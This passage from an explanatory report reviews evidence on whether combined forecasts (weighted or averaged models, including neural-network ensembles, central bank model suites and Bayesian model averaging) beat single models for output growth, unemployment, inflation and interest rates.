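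The plain average did poorly partly because of which networks were in the pools. In the pools with varied ridge penalties, a fifth of the networks had a penalty so strong that their forecasts stayed close to zero. For the most accurate design, varying both the leak rate and the penalty raised the plain average's relative MSFE from 0.96 to 1.10. It lowered the relative MSFE of follow-the-leader from 0.77 to 0.61, because the more varied pool also contained better networks to follow.

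### Choosing a model or averaging several

Follow-the-leader is hardly a combination, because it uses one network's forecast at a time except when networks tie. Its success therefore shows the value of choosing a model and revising the choice. AdaHedge often behaved similarly. In one ensemble, it gave five of the 1,000 networks over 80% of the weight after the financial crisis, and follow-the-leader used the same network from within a year of the start until 2019. In another ensemble, though, AdaHedge kept the weights nearly equal until mid-2010, and the leading network kept changing until 2012.

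This success is surprising because Clemen and Winkler found that the latest error was almost no help in predicting which model would do well next. Follow-the-leader uses the total error since the start, which is less noisy. The timing of the crisis probably helped too, because it came in the first two years of the evaluation, when growth swung widely and the networks' errors would have differed most. This provided a strong early signal for setting the weights, and the combined forecast could benefit from it over the ten calmer years that followed. If the crisis had come at the end, the weights until then would have depended on small differences in quiet quarters.

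To see how much large errors mattered, Ballarin and colleagues capped the squared errors used to set the weights. A high cap changed the MSFEs of follow-the-leader and AdaHedge by no more than about 6%. With a somewhat lower cap, the change in follow-the-leader's MSFE ranged from -26% to +23%, while AdaHedge's changed by at most 10%. AdaHedge is safer because it does not depend on which network is slightly ahead.

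Their simulations also support the distinction Qian and colleagues draw between matching the best model and improving on it. The simulated outcome depends on 30 predictors, and each model uses a random five of them. When the pool also contained the correct model with all 30, follow-the-leader's MSFE was about 1% higher than that model's, while the plain average's was roughly 50% higher. Without the correct model, the plain average was 2% to 4% better than the best single model in hindsight, and follow-the-leader was 3% to 4% worse.

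The mathematical guarantees in the paper add little confidence for a record this short. For follow-the-leader with independent losses between zero and one, expected regret is at most

2 + (2 ln *N* + 4)/Δ²,

where Δ is the gap between the expected losses of the best and second-best networks. The limit doesn't grow with time, which is attractive in theory. But with 1,000 networks and a generous gap of 0.1, it is about 1,784, while regret over 48 quarters cannot exceed 48 in any case. Ballarin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are conservative. They also assume that each loss is known before the next forecast, which is true only one quarter ahead.

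The redrawn pools show that the results do not depend on one lucky draw of random connections. Follow-the-leader beat the network chosen beforehand in 61% to 95% of the redraws, depending on the ensemble. However, every redraw uses the same 48 quarters of US history. The data are the June 2021 releases, so the networks learned from revised figures that no forecaster had in 2008. The results also do not cover the pandemic or any horizon beyond a quarter.

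A plain average can still work well with machine-learning models if the forecaster removes the weak ones first. Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, estimated Singapore's current-quarter GDP growth from 2017 to mid-2023 with penalised regressions, neural networks and other methods. Most model families typically cut errors by 40% to 60% compared with a random walk, an autoregression and a factor model. Attolico then used a statistical test to select the best models, and both plain and weighted averages of these improved accuracy further. Like the US study, this one concerns the very near term.

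### Central banks' suites of models

Central banks need forecasts two or three years ahead because interest rates take time to affect the economy. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) concludes that very simple, or naive, forecasts are often hard to beat consistently, partly because agencies revise GDP so much that forecasters' starting point is uncertain.

In 2005 the Bank of England built a suite of statistical models that forecast output growth and inflation without judgement, to compare with its policymakers' projections. *Forecast combination and the Bank of England's suite of statistical forecasting models* (Kapetanios, Labhard and Price, 2007) describes more than a dozen models for growth, including a random walk, an autoregression, several kinds of vector autoregression, a factor model using over 60 series, and two non-linear models that allow growth to behave differently in different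 phases of the economy. The Bank combined the models' forecasts with equal weights and with AIC weights.

Kapetanios and colleagues compared the forecasts with those from an autoregression over 32 quarters, from the second quarter of 1997 to the first quarter of 2005. Most of the single models did worse than the autoregression for most of that time, although the two non-linear models beat it at most horizons. The main combinations beat it at many horizons, for both growth and inflation. As in Stock and Watson's seven-country study, averaging produced useful forecasts from mostly unimpressive models. But a forecaster who had known to use one of the non-linear models could apparently have done well without combining.

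The result comes from an unusually calm period. When growth stays close to its average, every forecast has a small error, so a sophisticated model can improve little on a simple one. Kapetanios and colleagues warn that, more than a few quarters ahead, a forecast that always equals the average is hard to beat. The eight years also contain only four separate two-year periods, and none includes a British recession.

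The Bank later used the suite as a benchmark for COMPASS, a model of the whole economy based on economic theory. *Evaluating UK point and density forecasts from an estimated DSGE model* compares the suite's combined statistical forecast with COMPASS's forecast before, during and after the financial crisis. It also includes the policymakers' forecasts, which draw on more information than either. A combined forecast is a useful benchmark even if it is seldom the most accurate, because the comparison shows how much accuracy theory or judgement adds to a forecast based on data alone.

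Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, gives more weight to models with better forecasting records. Bjørnland, Jore and colleagues (2008), in *Improving and Evaluating Short Term Forecasts at the Norges Bank*, evaluated the models from the second quarter of 1999 onwards and found that this weighted combination improved on the individual models' forecasts. Jore (2012), in *Evaluating real-time forecasts from Norges Bank's system for averaging models*, compared the system with the Bank's published forecasts of GDP growth and inflation and concluded that it performed quite well.

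Jore's comparison includes the versions of the system that the Bank used from 2008 to the end of 2010. This is a rare record of combined forecasts that nobody could have adjusted with hindsight, and it covers a severe recession. But three years of quarterly forecasts are too few to separate skill from luck, and Jore compared them with the Bank's own judgement rather than with a single model.

The Bank has since replaced the system with SMART. Bowe, Friis and colleagues (2023), in *A SMARTer way to forecast*, report that SMART has more models and a database of figures as they stood at the time. Robstad, in *A Smarter way to forecast*, says it averages models, weighted by forecast performance, for all key macroeconomic variables. The database could eventually support a proper test at longer horizons, but so far the Norwegian evidence mostly concerns the near term. The older system averaged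 short-term models, and in the process Robstad describes, estimates for the current and next quarter go into a separate core model, which the Bank uses alongside judgement to prepare its published forecasts.

### Growth a year or more ahead

The clearest figures for longer horizons still come from Stock and Watson's study of seven countries. The simple average of the forecasts was only as accurate as an autoregression. Combinations with slowly changing weights did better, mostly because of the results for Italy and Japan.

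A combined forecast can be useful a year ahead even if its MSFE is no lower, because it may describe the uncertainty better. In *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) examined models that each predict growth from its own past and one other variable. They turned each model's forecast into a set of probabilities by assuming that its errors follow a normal distribution. For every outcome, they then calculated the model's probability of a value that low or lower. If the probabilities are right, these numbers are spread evenly between zero and one.

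Most of the individual models failed at least one of the tests, but an equal-weights average of their distributions was well calibrated, particularly for growth a year ahead. Rossi and Sekhposyan did not compare the models' accuracy, so they give no relative MSFEs. They also found signs that the quality of the probabilities changed over time, more for growth than for inflation and especially a year ahead. A forecast range that was reliable on average could therefore have been too narrow in some decades and too wide in others.

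### Few tests on unemployment

Combining forecasts should help more for unemployment than for output growth. Unemployment is persistent, so the models' forecasts of it stay different for longer, and the weights still matter a year or two ahead. But the studies with results at those horizons, including those on the European Survey of Professional Forecasters, compare estimated weights with a simple average, so they don't show whether any combination beats a single model.

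Lee and Lee's test with 119 models is an exception, but only for forecasts one to three months ahead, where the plain average was less accurate than a simple autoregression. The boosted combination's mean squared forecast error was about 8% lower than the autoregression's at one and two months, but practically equal to it at three.

None of these studies separates recessions from calm periods, although unemployment tends to rise quickly in a recession and fall slowly afterwards. The US had no recession in the ten years of Lee and Lee's evaluation, and the gains in the European survey also come from years when unemployment mostly fell. Weights estimated in such periods could favour models that predict a continued slow decline, and those models would forecast poorly when a recession begins.

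### Does one stronger model remove the need to combine?

A single model might make combining unnecessary if it could learn from many others. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) built such a model, *MACROCAST*, for US monthly data. They first trained a small neural network on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, sudden shifts and other patterns. Then, for each month in which they made forecasts, they fitted a factor model, vector autoregressions and simple autoregressions to the figures available that month. They trained the network further on artificial data from these models and on reshuffled blocks of the figures. MACROCAST therefore learns from several standard forecasting models but produces one forecast, so it needs no combination weights.

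MACROCAST was tested on 123 series from August 1999 to December 2024, excluding forecasts for January to June 2020. Its forecasts were compared with the figures published about six months after each target date. The ratios in the paper divide a model's root mean squared forecast error (root MSFE) by that of an autoregression with one lag. For unemployment, MACROCAST's ratio was 0.98 at three months and 1.00 at nine and twelve months. The table shows the squares of these ratios, which are relative MSFEs. It also includes two other pretrained models, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Salesforce's Moirai2-Small, and two standard econometric models.

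| Unemployment forecast | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.67 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.66 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Factor model | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

MACROCAST was the least accurate of the five models at one month but among the most reliable at longer horizons. No model was best at every horizon. Chronos-2 may have an unfair advantage because its training data could include some of the outcomes it had to forecast, a problem MACROCAST is designed to avoid.

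The ratios of 1.00 may make the models look worse than they are. Carriero and colleagues transform each series before forecasting it, and the standard transformation for unemployment is the change from one month to the next. If they measured the errors in the same way, the twelve-month figure describes how well a model predicts the change in a single month a year away, which is close to impossible with any method. It would not show how well the models forecast the unemployment rate itself. MACROCAST still had a relative MSFE of 0.81 for payroll employment at twelve months, so some series can be predicted a year ahead. For industrial production, a monthly measure of output, its relative MSFE was 0.95 at three months and 1.00 at twelve.

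Carriero and colleagues compared only individual models, so their results cannot show that MACROCAST makes combining unnecessary. If anything, the one-month results suggest that combining would help, because Chronos-2 and the vector autoregression are about equally accurate at that horizon and work in very different ways. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, a plain average of the two would have an MSFE 10% below either model's, or about 0.59 times the autoregression's. With a correlation of 0.95, the reduction would be only 2.5%. The team also found in earlier work that a hybrid of econometric and pretrained models did better than either type alone.

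The best evidence on recessions comes from the same study, although it too concerns a single model. Carriero and colleagues tracked accuracy over successive twelve-month periods and found that MACROCAST's advantage was concentrated around downturns, especially the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. The autoregression was hard to beat in the calm years of the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019. It also forecast unemployment more accurately than MACROCAST from 2022 to 2024, as the labour market cooled.

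A forecaster who could recognise a recession early would use MACROCAST during the recession and the other model the rest of the time. Without that ability, a forecaster might average the two forecasts, which would be less accurate than MACROCAST in a downturn but more accurate than it in calm years. Weights based on the latest errors would tend to shift too late, since unemployment often rises sharply within a few months. Nobody appears to have tested which of these approaches works best for unemployment.

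### Results by horizon

The table lists the comparisons between combined forecasts and a single model. There is little evidence beyond one year even for output, where the two-year figures come from forecasts that end before 2000. Łapiński and Ziółkowski's forecasts run for decades, but their published comparison is between two versions of one ensemble. For unemployment, the only one-year figure is for a single model.

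| Series | Horizon | Forecast | Weights | MSFE relative to an autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth | 1 quarter | Plain average of 1,000 networks | Fixed | 1.06 |
| US GDP growth | 1 quarter | The same networks with AdaHedge | Updated | 0.76 |
| UK GDP growth | Various | Bank of England suite | Equal or AIC | Below 1 at many horizons |
| Output, seven countries | 2 quarters | Plain average | Fixed | 0.96 |
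| Output, seven countries | 2 quarters | Slowly changing weights | Updated | 0.90 |
| Output, seven countries | 1 year | Plain average | Fixed | 0.99 |
| Output, seven countries | 1 year | Slowly changing weights | Updated | 0.87 |
| Output, seven countries | 2 years | Plain average | Fixed | 1.00 |
| Output, seven countries | 2 years | Slowly changing weights | Updated | 0.89 |
| US unemployment | 1 and 2 months | Boosted combination of 119 models | Estimated | About 0.92 |
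| US unemployment | 3 months | Boosted combination of 119 models | Estimated | About 1.0 |
| US unemployment | 1 year | MACROCAST, a single model | None | 1.00 |
| Unemployment | Beyond 1 year | Any combination | – | No figure |

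## Do combined forecasts beat single models on prices and interest rates?

Combining forecasts has improved accuracy more for inflation than for output, at least relative to an autoregression. For US consumer prices, a plain average of forecasts from 93 models had a mean squared forecast error 20% lower than an autoregression's at one year ahead and 16% lower at two years, and Bayesian weights did slightly better. In calm years, however, a good model based on past inflation can be as accurate as a combination. Combined forecasts of interest rates have also beaten the usual benchmark, a random walk, but there is less evidence on the size of the gain a year or more ahead.

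### Why simple inflation forecasts are hard to beat

Many inflation forecasts start from the Phillips curve, the idea that prices rise faster when unemployment is low. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that Phillips curve forecasts were less accurate than a random walk forecast. Wright (2003), in *Forecasting U.S. Inflation by Bayesian Model Averaging*, adds that this result depends heavily on the period and the measure of inflation. Forecasters still use a benchmark named after Atkeson and Ohanian, which predicts that inflation will equal its average over the past twelve months.

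Such a benchmark does well because the average level of inflation can shift. Suppose inflation averages 6% for twenty years and then settles at 2%. After twelve months at 2%, an autoregression fitted to the earlier years, with a coefficient of 0.7 a year, predicts 3.2% for the next year and 4.0% for the year after. The trailing average predicts 2% for both. Adding unemployment or share prices to the autoregression does not correct its outdated average, and Stock and Watson found that such predictors seldom help for long.

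Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017) compared single-series models, models with many predictors and forecast combinations. The combinations and the models with many predictors did best on real quantities such as output. But an ARMA(1,1) model, which uses only the latest value and the latest forecast error, beat the models with many predictors on changes in inflation.

Simple benchmarks may be easier to beat at long horizons. Paranhos (2021), in *Predicting Inflation with Neural Networks*, found that neural networks beat an autoregression and two stronger benchmarks on US inflation mainly one to two years ahead. Economic data other than past prices helped most during and after the recession of 2008 and 2009. These were single networks, so a combined forecast that beats an autoregression two years ahead may still not be the best available.

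### Ninety-three models of US inflation

Wright began by arguing that equal weights cannot always be best. A forecaster could average two of the forecasts, add that average to the pool as a new forecast and weight the enlarged pool equally. This would change the weights on the original forecasts, and the two sets of weights could not both be best.

To find better weights, Wright used quarterly US data from 1960 to mid-2003 and 93 models, each predicting inflation from its own latest value and one other variable, such as unemployment, housing starts or the oil price. The weights come from Bayesian model averaging with equal prior probabilities. Because all the models have the same number of coefficients, the penalty for complexity cancels out, and each weight is proportional to

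1 / (*S*ᵢ²)^(*T*/2*h*),

where *T* is the number of quarters, *h* is the horizon in quarters, and

*S*ᵢ² = total variation in inflation − [*φ*/(1 + *φ*)] × the part that model *i* explains.

The forecaster chooses *φ*, which controls how far the weights can move from equality. Suppose two models explain 70% and 75% of the variation over 120 quarters, and the forecast horizon is a year. The better model gets a weight of 0.83 with *φ* = 5 and 0.58 with *φ* = 0.5, and the weights become equal as *φ* approaches zero. Dividing by *h* allows for the overlap between successive forecasts. Without that adjustment, the better model's weight at *φ* = 5 would be 0.998.

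Wright made forecasts from 1971 onwards, re-estimating the models and weights each quarter. The table gives MSFEs relative to an autoregression, and the Bayesian weights use *φ* = 5. The two deflators are broader price indices, one for all output and one for consumer spending.

| Price index and horizon | Equal weights, 1971–86 | Bayesian weights, 1971–86 | Equal weights, 1987–2003 | Bayesian weights, 1987–2003 |
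|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, 1 year | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Consumer prices, 2 years | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Core consumer prices, 1 year | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Core consumer prices, 2 years | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GDP deflator, 1 year | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| GDP deflator, 2 years | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Consumption deflator, 1 year | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
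| Consumption deflator, 2 years | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The Bayesian weights beat equal weights in every row and both periods. For forecasts two years ahead, their MSFE was 3% to 4% lower in the first period and 12% to 17% lower in the second. Wright suggests that the longer record available by then may explain the improvement.

Wright judged *φ* = 2 and *φ* = 5 to be the best settings after seeing the results. But all five settings, from 0.5 to 20, beat equal weights one and two years ahead, so choosing in hindsight does not explain the gains at those horizons. A poor choice of *φ* could still make short-horizon forecasts worse. With *φ* = 20, the MSFE for core prices one quarter ahead was 5% higher than the autoregression's, whereas with equal weights it was 4% lower.

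Wright also counted how often the Bayesian forecast was closer to the outcome than the plain average. With *φ* of 5 or less, the difference was generally significant at the 10% level for forecasts three or more quarters ahead. Under the test's approximation, significance at a one-year horizon requires the Bayesian forecast to be closer in at least 64% of quarters.

The comparison with the autoregression is less convincing. Wright fitted it to all the data since 1960, so after 1986 its long-run average still reflected the high inflation of the 1970s. A trailing average might have been harder to beat. Agencies also revise many of the predictors. Using only asset prices, which they do not revise, raised the relative MSFE for consumer prices a year ahead, measured over the whole period, from 0.80 to 0.90 with equal weights and from 0.75 to 0.88 with Bayesian weights. Some of the increase may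 be due to the smaller pool of only 23 models.

These results conflict with Clark and McCracken's, in which Bayesian averaging did worse than a plain average on US core inflation over much the same years. Clark and McCracken's pools contained two models each, so there was little to gain from reducing the weight on bad ones. Many of the 93 predictors in Wright's pool are probably useless, and Wright's weights can reduce their influence without relying on any one model.

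The published version, *Forecasting US inflation by Bayesian model averaging* (Wright, 2009), also reports that the Bayesian weights generally did better than equal ones. In *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, Koop and Korobilis (2011) let both the coefficients and the forecasting model change over time. This approach forecast quarterly US inflation substantially better than models that use past inflation alone.

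### UK inflation before and after 2020

Wright's forecasts end long before the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested combined forecasts of UK inflation through that episode, one to 24 months ahead, in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*. Each forecast is for the change in consumer prices during a single month, so a 12-month-ahead forecast made in January 2022 is for inflation during January 2023, not over the whole year.

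They combined three forecasts:

- **Past inflation alone.** A seasonal time-series model, which they reselected each month from 64 versions and a twelve-month trailing average, according to accuracy over the previous 48 months.
- **Macroeconomic data.** Gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs are 36 series, including wages, house prices, exchange rates and energy prices.
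- **Price microdata.** The same method applied to about 90,000 individual prices that the Office for National Statistics collects in a typical month.

Products constantly enter and leave the price data, so the researchers could not use each product as a predictor. Instead, they calculated 11 statistics for each of 11 spending categories: the share of prices that did not change, the average change among those that did, and the nine deciles of those changes. Twelve months of these statistics give 1,452 predictors.

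The researchers refitted all three models on a rolling window of up to ten years. They set the weights with a version of Fixed Share, the updating rule described earlier, and changed them only after a forecast's outcome was known. The weights started equal for forecasts of January 2007. The official consumer price index is not revised, so the weights did not depend on provisional outcomes.

From 2015 to 2019, the forecast from past inflation alone was the most accurate of the three at all 24 horizons. The mean absolute error, or the average size of the misses, was about 25% higher for the microdata forecast and 16% higher for the macroeconomic one. The combined forecast did almost as well as the one from past inflation. Its error was 1.2% higher on average, but it was more accurate at nine of the horizons.

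From 2020 to 2024, the combined forecast beat the forecast based on past inflation at every horizon, by 16% on average. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points of monthly inflation. The last column shows the largest error that equal weights could have had.

| Months ahead | Past inflation, 2015–19 | Combined, 2015–19 | Past inflation, 2020–24 | Combined, 2020–24 | Upper limit for equal weights, 2020–24 |
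|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.139 | 0.392 | 0.344 | 0.370 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.147 | 0.427 | 0.351 | 0.396 |
| 12 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.435 |
| 18 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.474 | 0.422 | 0.458 |
| 24 | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.581 | 0.427 | 0.473 |

The combined forecast's gain over the benchmark, a model of past inflation, was only 3% at twelve months but around 30% at the longest horizons. None of the forecasts predicted the surge of 2021 and 2022 a year ahead. The combined forecast did better mainly because the benchmark predicted that high inflation would continue into 2023 and 2024, while the others predicted a decline. The benchmark's error stayed near 0.47 at 15 to 20 months but rose to between 0.58 and 0.71 at 21 to 24 months, so much of the gain at the longest horizons reflects how poorly the benchmark did there.

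In 2020–24, the combination was also more accurate than all three of its members at 13 of the 24 horizons. At those horizons, even someone who knew in advance which member would do best would have been better off using the combination.

### Would equal weights have done as well?

Chen and colleagues compared the combination with its members, with a version that leaves out the microdata and with a single large model, but their main results do not include a plain average of the members' forecasts. The absolute error of such an average cannot exceed the average of the members' absolute errors, so the last column of the table gives an upper limit on its error, calculated from their figures.

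By this calculation, equal weights must have beaten the model of past inflation at 22 of the 24 horizons after 2020. Their average gain was at least 8%, half the gain from updated weights, and would have been larger if the individual models' errors partly cancelled out. At the three- and twelve-month horizons, the upper limit on the error of equal weights is above the error of the model of past inflation, so the published figures do not show which was better. They also do not show whether updated weights did better than equal weights after 2020.

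Updating the weights may have helped more in the calm years. Under the same limit, the average error from equal weights in 2015–19 could have been up to 13.5% above that of the model of past inflation, compared with 1.2% for the updated weights. The actual loss from equal weights was probably much smaller, but updating clearly kept the two weaker forecasts from adding much error.

The weights moved less than the change in accuracy might suggest. At six months ahead, the average weight on the microdata forecast rose from 0.21 before 2020 to 0.41 afterwards. At twelve months it rose from 0.32 to 0.36, with a peak in 2023, and at the longest horizons it fell slightly. This is partly because the updating rule shares out 2% of the weight equally each month, which accumulates over the horizon. For a 24-month forecast, 38% of the total weight is split equally regardless of how accurate each forecast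 has been, so no forecast can have a weight below 0.13.

A faster rule might not have helped, since letting the learning rate vary changed the average error by less than 0.3% in either period. Chen and colleagues also tried AdaHedge, which had worked best for the random networks forecasting US growth, but it performed poorly.

### Weights fixed before 2020

A forecaster who fixed the weights at the end of 2019 could still have kept some of the gain from combining. One way was to make each weight inversely proportional to the square of that forecast's mean absolute error in 2015–19. For forecasts two years ahead, the weights would have been 0.25 on the microdata forecast, 0.35 on the macroeconomic forecast and 0.40 on past inflation. These fixed weights would have made the error in 2020–24 at least 17% lower than that of past inflation alone, while updated weights made it 27% lower. For forecasts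 six months ahead, fixed weights would have reduced the error by at least 6%, while updated weights reduced it by 18%.

In 2019 the model of past inflation had the best record at every horizon, but using it alone would have given up the entire gain from combining. Updating the weights could not have helped much at first. Every two-year forecast for 2020 and 2021 was made in 2018 or 2019, so its weights could not reflect any errors from the pandemic or the surge in prices.

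Chen and colleagues chose which forecasts to include using the full record from 2007 to 2024, which gives the combination some benefit of hindsight. Their scan test searches every stretch of 6 to 12 months, at every horizon, for a period in which a new forecast beat one already in the combination. Like White's reality check, it adjusts for the number of comparisons. They also ran a test over the whole sample. To be added, a forecast needed to pass only one of the two tests against each existing member.

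The microdata forecast qualified narrowly, passing only one of the two tests in each comparison. Against past inflation, it passed the scan test (*p* = 0.041) but failed the full-sample test (*p* = 0.152). Against the macroeconomic forecast, it passed the full-sample test (*p* = 0.026) but failed the scan test (*p* = 0.258). Because a forecast needed to pass only one test, the chance of admitting a useless one was above 5% in each comparison. With only the data available in 2019, the microdata forecast might well have been left out.

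The microdata contributed only a small part of the gain. After 2020, combining only the macroeconomic forecast and past inflation beat past inflation alone by 13% on average. Adding the microdata lowered the error by a further 2.9% on average and by up to 9.5%, but raised it at five horizons. Before 2020, adding the microdata made almost no difference on average and raised the error by more than 9% at the three longest horizons.

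Combining separate forecasts also worked better than giving one model all the data. A single boosted-tree model using the price statistics, macroeconomic series and past inflation did much worse than the combination before 2020 and slightly worse afterwards, although in the later period it was better at forecasting 21 to 24 months ahead. Chen and colleagues attribute its poor results in calm years to overfitting.

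All of the post-2020 evidence comes from one country and one surge in inflation. The results also use absolute errors. Mean squared forecast error (MSFE) would give more influence to the largest errors, which came from outcomes that no model in the pool predicted.

### Why interest rates are compared with a random walk

De Pooter, Ravazzolo and van Dijk (2007) explain in *Predicting the Term Structure of Interest Rates* that bond yields of all maturities return to a long-run average so slowly, if at all, that a forecast of no change is hard to beat.

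For example, suppose a yield follows a monthly autoregression with a coefficient of 0.99 and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A random-walk forecast a year ahead then has an MSFE only 6% higher than the true model's. A forecaster who knows the right coefficient but whose estimate of the long-run average is off by 2.1 percentage points does no better than the random walk. Mistakes of that size are easy to make after a lasting fall in interest rates.

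Bond prices also imply forecasts of interest rates. If a one-year bond yields 4.0% and a two-year bond 4.5%, the implied one-year rate a year from now is about 5.0%. Under the expectations hypothesis, such differences in yield reflect expected changes in short rates. In practice, long yields also include compensation for risk, so the implied rate is not a pure forecast, but it can still be useful in a combined forecast.

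Guidolin and Timmermann (2009), in *Forecasts of US short-term interest rates*, combined forecasts of this kind with others from time-series models and macroeconomic variables. They also allowed for regimes, which are periods in which rates behave differently. Combining the models and allowing for regimes both helped improve the forecasts on later data. Imposing restrictions from the expectations hypothesis also helped at long horizons, perhaps because the restrictions leave less to estimate.

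Sarno, Thornton and Valente studied the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve targets. They found that combining forecasts generally brought a modest improvement over even the best single model.

### Combined forecasts of bond yields

De Pooter and colleagues tested a wider range of models on US Treasury yields at 13 maturities, from one month to ten years. Their data start in 1970, and the forecasts cover 1994 to 2003. The models include autoregressions, vector autoregressions and the Nelson-Siegel model, which describes the yields at all maturities with a few factors such as their overall level and slope. They also include models that assume no one can make a riskless profit by trading bonds of different maturities.

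They ran each model with and without three factors that summarise 116 macroeconomic series. They lagged most of these series by a month to avoid using figures before their release. The lag does not remove the effect of later revisions, so the models with macroeconomic data may still have had some advantage.

No model did well throughout. The Nelson-Siegel model was accurate in the 1990s but poor in the early 2000s, when short-term rates fell sharply and the gap between long and short rates widened. Models with macroeconomic data did better in that later period. Models without macroeconomic data did particularly well when yields were more stable, sometimes with a root MSFE more than 30% below the random walk's (an MSFE less than half as large).

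Combined forecasts, especially those that use Bayesian model averaging, consistently beat the random walk across maturities and subperiods. De Pooter and colleagues attribute this to the models' different strengths. But the ten years of forecasts include only one period of sharply falling rates, so they provide little evidence on how quickly the weights can adjust to such a change.

The random walk later became even harder to beat at short maturities. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve held its policy rate near zero for seven years, so a forecast of no change was almost exactly right for much of that time. The Nelson-Siegel model did far worse than the random walk on short and medium yields. Combining forecasts narrowed this gap, but a forecaster could have avoided it more simply by giving the random walk most of the weight.

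Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals with Application*, forecast US Treasury yields at 15 maturities, using data for 2006 to 2025, but only one month ahead. They argue that longer forecasts based on macroeconomic data would react too late, because policy and geopolitical events move yields before they affect the data. They use combined forecasts only as a baseline. Their main finding is that the errors of a linear yield model contain a common component related to the business cycle. If every model in a pool leaves out that component, averaging their forecasts cannot remove the resulting error.

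### Calm periods and large shocks

For both inflation and yields, the forecasts that did best after a large shock were often poor in calm periods. The UK results suggest that including them was still worthwhile for a forecaster who cares about the average size of errors. Averaged over all 24 horizons, the combination's error was 0.002 percentage points higher than that of a forecast from past inflation alone in 2015–19, but 0.081 points lower in 2020–24. By this rough estimate, the gain from one year like 2020–24 would offset the losses from about forty years like 2015–19.

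The estimated gain from combining forecasts depends on the benchmark as well as the period. Wright's combinations did well against an autoregression even in the fairly calm years after 1986, while Chen and colleagues found no gain in calm years against a model they reselected every month. Some of the gain in Wright's test may therefore come from correcting an outdated average, which a better single model could also have done.

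For interest rates, de Pooter and colleagues' results suggest a similar role for models with macroeconomic data, but there is no comparable estimate of how much accuracy is lost by including them in calm years. Updating the weights may also help less than it does for inflation. UK inflation took many months to rise and fall, so the weights at short horizons had time to respond. Bond yields can adjust to news within days, and much of the movement may be over before the forecast errors lead to more weight on a different model. A forecaster who wants protection against such shocks would need to give the macroeconomic models some weight beforehand.
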